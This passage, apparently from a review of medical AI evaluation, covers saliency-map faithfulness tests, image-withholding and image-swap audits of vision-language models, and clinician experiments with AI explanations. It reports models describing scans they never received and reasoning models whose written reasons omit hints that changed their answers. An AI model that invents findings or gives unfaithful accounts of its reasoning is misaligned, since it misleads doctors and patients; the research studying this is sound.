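A network may give the right diagnosis for the wrong reason, and counting correct answers can't reveal this. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of two brain scans that a network correctly classified as cancerous. The auditors used ReX, a tool that looks for a part of the image that is enough to produce the network's answer. In one scan this part largely matched the tumour, but in the other it was the patient's eyeball.

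A heat map can mark the right region without showing what the network responded to there. Auditors can use generated images to try to identify that feature, as DeGrave and colleagues have done with networks that classify skin lesions.

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a mole a score of 0.8 for melanoma. A second network, trained to produce realistic photographs, changes the photograph just enough to lower the score to 0.2. A dermatologist then compares the two versions and describes the difference. The mole may be paler in the second version, which would be a medically sensible reason for the lower score. Or the mole may look the same while the skin around it has become pinker, which would suggest that the first network responds to the lighting. Auditors repeat this with many photographs and count how often dermatologists mention each difference.

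The generating network may change several features at once, and the dermatologist may notice one that had no effect on the score. The auditors therefore need a further test, such as changing only the colour of the surrounding skin in new photographs and measuring how much the score changes. An average change of 0.3 would show that the network responds to that colour, and would be stronger evidence than a dermatologist's impression of a pair of pictures.

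This kind of audit can find a factor that nobody suspected, whereas a subgroup test needs someone to choose the groups first. If the lighting differs between clinics, an external test might show that the network has become less accurate, but not why. However, doctors can name only factors they can see, so they would probably have had little success with the networks that predicted patients' race, which still worked on images that radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

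### Withholding the image

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. Developers often test them on medical exam questions that include images. A simple audit is to remove the image and ask the question again.

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on medical questions with and without the accompanying images. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 80.9% right with the images and 67.6% without. Many of those questions describe the patient's symptoms, so a good doctor could also answer some of them from the text alone. The team therefore chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed required the images. GPT-5 got 66.3% of these right with the images and 37.7% without, compared with 20% for random guessing.

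To find out where the extra correct guesses came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20%. The model had apparently relied on associations between the question and its original options. An older model, GPT-4o, scored only 3.4% without images because it often refused to answer. A test that counts only correct answers penalises these refusals, although a doctor would want a model to refuse if it hasn't received the scan.

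*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six collections of questions when the images were missing. This share includes lucky guesses, so it is less alarming than it sounds. For example, a model that gets 60% right with images and 45% without keeps 75% of its accuracy, but random guessing on questions with four options would get 25% right, which is 42% of the accuracy with images.

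The same study also found that models often described missing images when they were not told the images were missing. When the team asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans and photographs, its answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a doctor might receive a confident diagnosis based on no image. The team also trained a small text-only model on the public practice questions of a large chest X-ray test. On held-out questions from that test, it beat all the leading models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average, without seeing an X-ray. Testing on held-out questions did not prevent this, presumably because they had the same patterns of wording as the practice questions.

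Other models depend more clearly on the image. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), four small models lost between 7 and 20 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers withheld the pictures. One fell from 53.9% to 36.5%, while random guessing would score 25%. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) tested models on 60 Italian exam questions with blank pictures. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 25% and three other models' by less than 10%, though 10 percentage points on 60 questions is only six answers.

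A model's total score can change little even when many of its individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 50 without them. It may have answered 35 correctly both times, 25 only with the image and 15 only without it. The images then helped with 25 questions and apparently misled the model on 15. *JMed48k* (2026) uses this paired comparison on 2,579 questions from Japanese licensing exams.

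### Swapping one X-ray for another

Removing the image may not show how a model uses an image when it has one. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) therefore also swapped images. They asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. When a model answered correctly, they replaced the X-ray with another patient's and asked again. In one test the correct answer stayed the same, and in the other it was reversed. A model that reads X-rays perfectly would never change its answer in the first test and always change it in the second.

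The table shows results for the six systems that received images. Balanced accuracy is measured on questions that required the image, and a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| System | Changed answers when the correct answer was opposite | Changed answers when the correct answer was the same | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (images only) | 59.5% | 17.7% | 66.0% |
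| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% | 63.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% | 61.0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% | 48.9% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when they should have stayed the same as when they should have changed. The other four systems used the image, but when a new X-ray made a correct answer wrong, they kept that answer about half the time. RAD-DINO, which did best, is a foundation model, a network that is trained on a broad collection of images and that developers can adapt to many tasks. The team added a simple classifier to it for each finding.

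Testers could have exposed the two worst systems with ordinary statistics if they had chosen the right measure. On questions about whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med said "yes" to every question it answered. Its accuracy was 59.7% because "yes" was correct for that share of the questions, and its specificity was zero. On one set of questions where the finding was always present, a language model that received only the text scored 91.8%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Testers cannot measure specificity on a test set with no healthy patients, so they could easily mistake such a score for skill at reading X-rays.

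The swaps provided more information about the other four systems, because they showed how often a correct answer depended on the X-ray's content. The systems were no more confident in correct answers that depended on the area radiologists had marked as showing the finding than in correct answers that did not. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

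*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds two substitutions: the original image with its pixels shuffled, and a different image chosen to be hard to tell from the original. Shuffling keeps the brightness and colours but destroys the shapes. If a model gives the same answer for the shuffled image as for the original, the shapes probably played no part in that answer.

### Can external and subgroup tests replace an audit?

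Supporters of validation can argue that hospitals don't need to know about a shortcut if external and subgroup tests reveal the errors it causes. For example, the AUC of Zech's pneumonia network fell when the team tested each hospital separately. Researchers could not find the factor used by the networks that detect race, but they can still measure those networks' errors by group.

An external test can detect a shortcut only if the shortcut stops predicting the disease at the new hospital. A model that relies on a corner marker specific to one hospital will usually fail this test, but a model that relies on chest drains may pass it everywhere. A subgroup test can reveal the reliance on drains, but only after someone has suspected it and labelled the images. Audits help testers identify which factors to suspect. They also take less work than it may seem, because once an audit has found a factor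 in a few hundred images, testers know what to record in the rest.

The asthma case is harder for supporters of validation, because asthma was already in the records and the prediction was accurate for patients who had it. Data from more patients or hospitals would have confirmed the same result. The error was using a prediction about treated patients to decide whom to treat. A trial could have exposed the error, but so could a doctor who read the rule and asked why asthma appeared to be protective.

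Many audits do not require access to a network's weights. A hospital could test a commercial product by swapping, covering or removing images and comparing the answers, if the company allowed it to submit altered scans. It could also alter the text of a patient's record, for example by adding or deleting a diagnosis of asthma. Such tests show whether the output depends on a factor, but a doctor still has to judge whether that dependence would harm the patients the hospital wants to use the product for.

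## Tests of whether explanations match the model

A hospital can find out what a network depends on by altering scans one factor at a time, but someone has to guess which factors to alter. Developers offer post hoc explanations as a quicker way to identify those factors. Researchers seldom know which factors a network uses, so it is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful. They have still found some ways to test explanations, such as scrambling a network's weights, planting shortcuts in its training data, and erasing the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important.

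### How a program draws a heat map

The simplest heat map uses the same calculus as training. A program keeps the weights fixed and calculates how a small change in each pixel of an image x would alter the network's score S:

heat map = ∂S/∂x

Suppose a model gives an X-ray a pneumonia score of 0.400, and brightening one pixel by 0.01 would raise the score to 0.402. The gradient at that pixel is 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. The program calculates a gradient for every pixel and shows the largest ones in the strongest colours.

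A gradient measures only how the network's score responds to small changes in the image. If either of two hazy patches in the lungs is enough to make the network certain of pneumonia, slightly clearing one may not lower the score, so both could have gradients near zero. The integrated gradients method addresses this by fading the image in from a blank one and adding up each pixel's gradients along the way. It then multiplies each total by the difference between the pixel's values in the original and blank images.

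Grad-CAM, another common method, works with larger regions. The last image-processing layer of a typical network contains many coarse grids, called feature maps, which respond to different patterns. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aₖ a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the score across its cells, and adds the maps together:

heat = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

If one feature map has a weight of 0.5 and an activity of 4 at some position, and another has a weight of −0.2 and an activity of 3 there, the heat at that position is (0.5 × 4) + (−0.2 × 3) = 1.4. The program then stretches the coarse grid of heat values to the size of the image, so the result looks like a smooth blob.

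### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, treats a model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction.

| Inputs the model knows | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|
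| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Age only | 20% | 30% |
| Blood test only | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

For model A, adding age first raises the risk by 10 points, and adding the blood test then raises it by 40. In the opposite order, the blood test adds 20 points and age adds 30. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 20 points for age and 30 for the blood test. These add up to the 50-point difference between the average risk and this patient's risk.

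Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so programs have to approximate. Most models also can't run with an input missing, so the program fills the gap with values from other patients. The result depends partly on which patients it uses.

Model B has the same Shapley values as model A, 20 and 30, but it adds a fixed amount for each factor, while in model A each factor counts for more when the other is present. If the doctor discards the blood test result because the laboratory mixed up the samples, the risk falls from 60% to 30% in model B and to 20% in model A. Subtracting the blood test's 30 points from 60% therefore gives the correct risk only for model B.

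### Networks with scrambled weights

A heat map that shows what a network has learned should change when the learned weights are lost. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

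Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values, which show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score, soon became unrelated to the original signs. But people could still make out the photographed bird in the explanation even with several layers randomised. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image stays visible whatever the gradients are.

The team also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training images but could only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a neural network, also produced images much like some of the heat maps. A doctor who approves a heat map because it outlines something sensible might therefore approve one from a network that has learned nothing useful for diagnosis.

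*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. If a photograph contains one bird and little else, maps from a trained and an untrained network may both outline the bird. The researchers therefore made images that contained two objects and trained networks to identify one of them. On these images, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation marked the relevant object and passed the test.

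Results from tests on photographs of birds may not apply to medical images. Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). A method passed if scrambling the model's weights changed a patient's map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray. Five methods failed on images of collapsed lungs and two on images of pneumonia. Guided backpropagation passed on both sets of images, so whether it passes depends on the images and the pass mark. Grad-CAM passed in both the 2018 study and this one.

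### Marking the disease

Arun and colleagues also compared the maps with areas that experts had marked as diseased. They scored each map from 0 to 1, giving high scores to maps that covered most of the diseased area and little else. Their low benchmark was the average of the experts' markings on other patients, which gives the same map for everyone. Their high benchmark came from networks trained specifically to locate the disease.

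| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than the average map. Two methods located pneumonia better when the network's weights were random than when it was trained. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease train a network for that purpose.

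Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heat map methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*, a news article on the study, that all seven did worse than the radiologists at locating ten common conditions. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small abnormalities and on those with complicated shapes. It did better when the network was more confident, so it may be least useful in the doubtful cases where a doctor most wants help.

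Three-dimensional scans can be harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional network and judged that 37 marked the slice containing the lesion and none marked the lesion's core.

These studies measure whether a map agrees with experts about the disease, not whether it is faithful to the network. If a network relies on the chest drain to detect collapsed lungs, a faithful map would mark the drain and get a low score for location, while a map that marked the lung would get a high score and hide this reliance. XRAI, for example, located disease best but failed the test with scrambled weights on both sets of X-rays.

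### Erasing what the map marks

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by erasing the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring how far the network's score falls. Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 as they erase more pixels. The falls from the starting score are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.6. Researchers also need to erase pixels in a random order for comparison, because the score may fall whichever pixels are erased. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of 124 studies of explainable AI in medical imaging, recommends this kind of test, along with the reverse test of adding the highest-ranked pixels back.

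The test can mislead because an X-ray with grey holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the holes rather than to the loss of what they covered.

da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, used both kinds of test on networks that look for breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. GradCAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, agreed best with pathologists' markings. SHAP did best when da Silva erased pixels, with an average fall in score of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for GradCAM++ and 0.44 for Grad-CAM. A laboratory would therefore choose a different method depending on whether it wanted maps that pathologists found sensible or maps that reflected the network.

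The methods also disagreed about which areas were important. Da Silva measured the overlap between the areas marked by each pair of methods, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, where 1 means identical areas. At 0.52, two maps that each marked 100 pixels would have 52 in common. These results come from one collection of images, and da Silva measured agreement with pathologists only on cancerous patches that the networks had classified correctly. The comparison therefore did not cover maps of missed cancers, which an investigator would want to examine. The ranking of GradCAM++ above SHAP for agreement with pathologists is also uncertain, because the confidence intervals suggest a clear difference but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

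*Pathology Transport* (2026) reports a worse result for a newer kind of map, made by a model that redraws a diseased image as a healthy one. On images 28 pixels square, erasing the pixels that this map marked lowered a network's score no more than erasing random pixels. The map's ranking of the pixels was almost unrelated to Grad-CAM's (correlation −0.09).

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes similar disagreements in brain imaging. In one study, three networks were about equally accurate, but a method called LIME highlighted different regions for each. LIME hides random parts of an image and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. The disagreement may not be LIME's fault, since equally accurate networks can rely on different features. In another study, several methods gave different maps for the same output of the same network. These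 maps can't all show what mattered most unless the methods define "mattered" differently, which to some extent they do. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a pixel, while a Shapley value averages the effect of adding the pixel to many combinations of other pixels. A doctor can't tell from a coloured overlay which of these it shows.

The checks take little effort compared with training a network. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends them for several kinds of heat map and advises laboratories to test whether the maps stay stable across scanners, tissue stains and institutions.

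### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Engineers would most like an explanation to reveal a shortcut they haven't thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test whether explanations could do this. For example, they trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty.

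To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the team added the tag to images that the network had put in other age groups. They counted a network as defective if more than 85% of these images switched to "pre-puberty", and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the planted shortcuts. They then compared heat maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marked only the tag. On their scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated images usually score far below 0.1.

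| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (average of gradients on noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. An engineer who saw a bright tag on a heat map would have reason to investigate, but not to conclude that the network was defective. Pasting the tag onto other images, as the researchers did, would show her much more clearly whether the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the shortcut when it was a slight blur in the background.

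The team also tested a method called TCAV. The user collects examples of a concept, such as images with a tag, and the method measures how sensitive the network's output is to that concept. TCAV detected the tag and produced fewer false alarms than the heat maps, but only when the user thought to test for a tag.

In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a network that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without a warning about possible shortcuts, the median rating for a defective network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the network. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

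*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some post hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. A score from an experiment with planted shortcuts measures how much information an explanation contains, but an engineer with a single network and no defect-free copy to compare it with may be unable to extract that information.

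### Must a post hoc explanation be false?

Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong. If an explanation matched everything the network computes, it would be the same as the network, and nobody would need the original.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) describe a typical post hoc explanation as a second, simpler model that engineers fit to the network's predictions. If a decision tree gives the same answer as a network for 95% of patients, its reasons for the other 5% can't be the network's reasons, because they lead to a different answer. Even when the answers match, the tree may have used different information, such as an insulin prescription where the network used blood sugar. Babic and colleagues say such explanations give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they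 understand the network better.

Babic and colleagues add that explanations can be unstable. Changing a few pixels may produce a very different explanation, and even experts may not be able to say why. An explanation that points to the wrong cause can also obstruct an investigation after a mistake. They see a use for post hoc explanations in research, where people can test the hypotheses the explanations suggest, but they oppose making explanations a condition for selling a medical device. For decisions about fairness, such as who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would prefer a model that is interpretable from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

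Rudin's argument shows that a simple explanation can't be complete, but an incomplete statement can still be true. If pasting a hospital's tag onto an X-ray raises the image's score from 0.2 to 0.8, then "the tag raises the score of this image" is true, even though it leaves out nearly everything about the network. The charge of falsehood applies better to a simple model presented as a stand-in for the whole network.

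Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations, even partly false ones. They point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally untrue, and that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement. In their view, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people use the system. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can make such predictions has some understanding of what causes the output, and can better judge how much weight to give it.

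Researchers can measure explanations against the standard this defence sets. In the heart attack example, Shapley values would meet it for model B, where a doctor could correctly predict the effect of discarding the blood test, but not for model A. The comparison with human experts is less helpful, because accepting imperfect reasons from colleagues does not justify leaving a program's explanations untested.

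Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations, and they don't claim that explanations fully solve the problem of opacity. One of their remedies is to show several explanations together. Because the methods disagreed so much in da Silva's study, this could at least warn a pathologist that an explanation is uncertain. They also cite evidence that heat maps can improve radiologists' accuracy, but testing that effect requires experiments with doctors.

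### Networks that compare and networks that name

An alternative is to build a network whose reasons are part of its calculation. A prototype network, such as ProtoPNet, learns a set of typical image patches from its training cases. It compares a new image with each patch and adds up the similarities:

score = Σ (weight of prototype × similarity to prototype)

A radiologist can see that a breast mass got a high score because its edge resembled the edge of a particular malignant mass in the training data. The network actually computes the score from these similarities and their weights. But it computes the similarities with opaque layers, so it may match two patches because of their brightness when a radiologist would think they match because of their spiky edges.

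A concept bottleneck network first estimates features that doctors have named, then uses only those estimates to reach a diagnosis. IDx-DR has a similar structure, with separate detectors for different retinal lesions. If a concept bottleneck network wrongly reports a hemorrhage, a doctor can correct that estimate and see how the diagnosis changes. One risk is leakage, where an estimate such as 0.63 for "hemorrhage" also carries other information that helps predict the label.

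In some tests, networks designed to be interpretable have lost little accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues graded arthritis on knee X-rays using concepts such as bone spurs, and their networks were about as accurate as an ordinary one. In *A Case-Based Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Classification of Mass Lesions in Digital Mammography* (2021), Alina Barnett and colleagues built a prototype-based network that classified the edges of masses at least as accurately as an opaque network trained on the same data. These results may not hold for other tasks, particularly those where doctors don't know which concepts matter.

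Someone also has to label the concepts in thousands of training images. Da Silva points out that prototype networks need a different design and new training, which is an obstacle for a hospital whose existing network already has regulatory approval.

### Splitting a network's activity into features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for nameable features inside a network that already exists. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, such as rib edges and pacemakers, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activity, a, as a long list of features, f, and then tries to reconstruct the activity from that list:

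f = max(0, Wa + b)

â = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many features active at once. There may be thousands of features, but only a few are active for any one X-ray. Researchers or a language model then look at the images that activate a feature most and give it a name such as "pacemaker".

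A feature's name is a hypothesis about what the feature detects. A feature called "fluid around the lung" might instead respond to X-rays of patients lying down, if the sickest patients both have fluid and are X-rayed in that position. Researchers can check the name by treating the feature as a diagnostic test for fluid and measuring its sensitivity and specificity on new images, including X-rays of patients lying down who have no fluid.

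Even a correctly named feature may have no effect on the diagnosis. Researchers can test this by setting the feature to zero, leaving the rest of the layer's activity unchanged, and running the remaining layers. If the score for heart failure falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and switching off other, equally active features changes it by only about 0.02, then the feature strongly affects the score for that image. Repeating the test on many patients would show how general the effect is. Researchers need evidence both that the feature represents fluid and that it affects the diagnosis before they can say that the network diagnosed heart failure because it detected fluid.

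In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Kenza Bouzid and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes chest X-ray reports. They found features that seemed to correspond to medical devices, fluid around the lungs and enlarged hearts. They then tried to steer the reports by changing the activity of such features, with mixed success. Some of the features' names therefore described what activated them better than how they affected the report.

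Inspecting a network this way does not reduce its accuracy, because the original network still makes the diagnosis. If engineers replaced the layer's activity with the reconstruction, so that every diagnosis passed through the named features, the network could become less accurate because the reconstruction may lose information.

### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain its diagnosis fluently, but it produces the explanation in the same way as any other text, and the stated reasons may not be the factors that determined the answer. Researchers test this by changing something in the input and checking whether the stated reasons include it.

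Suppose a model diagnoses 100 cases, and adding the sentence "the referring doctor suspects pneumonia" changes 30 of its answers to pneumonia. If only 6 of those 30 explanations mention the referring doctor, up to 24 leave out a factor that changed the answer. Researchers also have to run the original cases twice, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If 5 answers change to pneumonia between those two runs, the added sentence probably caused only about 25 of the 30 changes.

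Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used hints of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) to test models that write out their reasoning before answering general exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these percentages may not apply to current ones.

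Johannes Moll and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. They altered the text or the image and examined six models' explanations. Proprietary models scored 25.0% for attributing their answers to the added cues, compared with 1.4% for open-source models, although some open-source models answered as accurately. Mentioning a cue did not guarantee that the rest of the explanation was based on the X-ray.

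Asadi and colleagues ran a simpler version of the test by withholding the image. If a model describes findings on a scan it never received, those findings could not have been the reasons for its diagnosis.

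## Experiments on how explanations change diagnoses

A doctor who reads an explanation still has to decide whether to accept the diagnosis, and the explanation helps her patient only if it improves that decision. Tests of faithfulness can't measure this, since she may misread a faithful explanation, or catch an error because an unfaithful one looks odd. Researchers have to run experiments with doctors to learn how explanations change diagnoses.

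### Right advice and wrong advice

Researchers usually collect cases with a known diagnosis and randomly assign doctors to three groups. One group gets no advice, another gets an AI system's diagnosis, and a third gets the diagnosis with an explanation. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the explanation. The researchers also include some wrong advice, either by picking cases that the system misdiagnoses or by building a system with a known fault.

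These experiments need to include wrong advice because average accuracy can mislead. Suppose a system chooses between two diagnoses and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Doctors who see only its answer follow it 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They get 56 cases right by following good advice and 6 by rejecting bad advice, or 62 in total. If adding an explanation raises the rate at which they follow both good and bad advice to 90%, they get 72 + 2 = 74 cases right. Yet they are no better at telling good advice from bad, and they accept 18 wrong answers instead of 14. If the system were right only half the time, the doctors would get 50 cases right with or without the explanation.

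Supporters of explanations hope they will help doctors follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong. Following wrong advice that the doctor could have caught is called overreliance, or automation bias. Rejecting right advice can also harm patients, so researchers have to report both kinds of error.

### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting the same advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a new title in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department.

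The team recruited 623 lay people, who judged whether a photograph showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin disease in a photograph. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 photographs shown to lay people and, on average, 9.5 of the 12 shown to physicians.

Everyone saw the network's prediction. One group saw only the prediction and the network's confidence in it. A second group also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a third saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and a fourth read a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI. The team gave GPT-4V the photograph and the network's diagnosis and asked it to justify that diagnosis, so its reasons did not describe how the network had reached it.

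The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when people had the AI's help.

| What people saw | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. Nearly all of the gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. Accuracy on melanomas hardly changed.

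Written reasons made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. With written reasons, the change in accuracy differed by 34.5 points between cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, compared with 23.2 points with the prediction alone. So large a difference between the two formats would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.032). The evidence is weaker for the larger gain when the AI was right and the larger loss when it was wrong, each taken separately.

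The written reasons did little more than persuade people to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with showing the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. They therefore raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than 6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) = 58% of the time, provided that people respond to a weaker AI in the same way. Average accuracy also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless visit to the doctor.

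Lay people could not judge the quality of the written explanations. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written explanations raised lay accuracy about 11 points more than heat maps and 9 points more than poorly chosen photographs. When the AI classified one irregular but harmless mole as a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can also be asymmetric, which a person without training had no way to know.

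### How well did the physicians resist?

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points at most, and no change was statistically significant. When it was right, their accuracy rose by roughly 33 points with the prediction alone and 22 with written reasons, judging by the study's regression tables. Orson Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while a less experienced person may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

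That may be true, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could rarely replace a correct answer. If a patient has Lyme disease and a physician changes her diagnosis from eczema to psoriasis because the AI suggests it, she has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy has not changed. The lay people started at about 70%, and their score fell each time they gave up a correct answer to follow wrong advice.

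Xu and colleagues tried to address this by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called people "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and found somewhat more of them among the students than among the physicians. But this definition also fits someone who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer in the cases it got wrong. Without deferring at all, a physician with an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would miss both of two cases with wrong advice 78% of the time.

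Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a news article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that the most deferential users were also the least accurate without AI. This result has the same problem, because part of the link follows from the definition of deference, since people who know less are more likely to be wrong whenever the AI is.

Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. In the preprint, physicians scored 8.1 points lower with written reasons than with the prediction alone, but the confidence interval ran from 20.7 points lower to 4.4 points higher, so the ranking could be due to chance.

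Written reasons may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when she is unsure can order a biopsy or refer the patient, so this could be valuable even if her first diagnosis is no better.

Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists trusted a system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it provided explanations. Xu and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their finding that the type of explanation made no clear difference to final accuracy. Greater confidence is not a benefit by itself, because if it rises on every case and accuracy doesn't, doctors will order fewer second tests for patients who need them.

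### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, for 2,020 assessments. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

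One group worked without a language model. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes mentioned a few findings, while the step-by-step answers averaged 189 words.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice, in points | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
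|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

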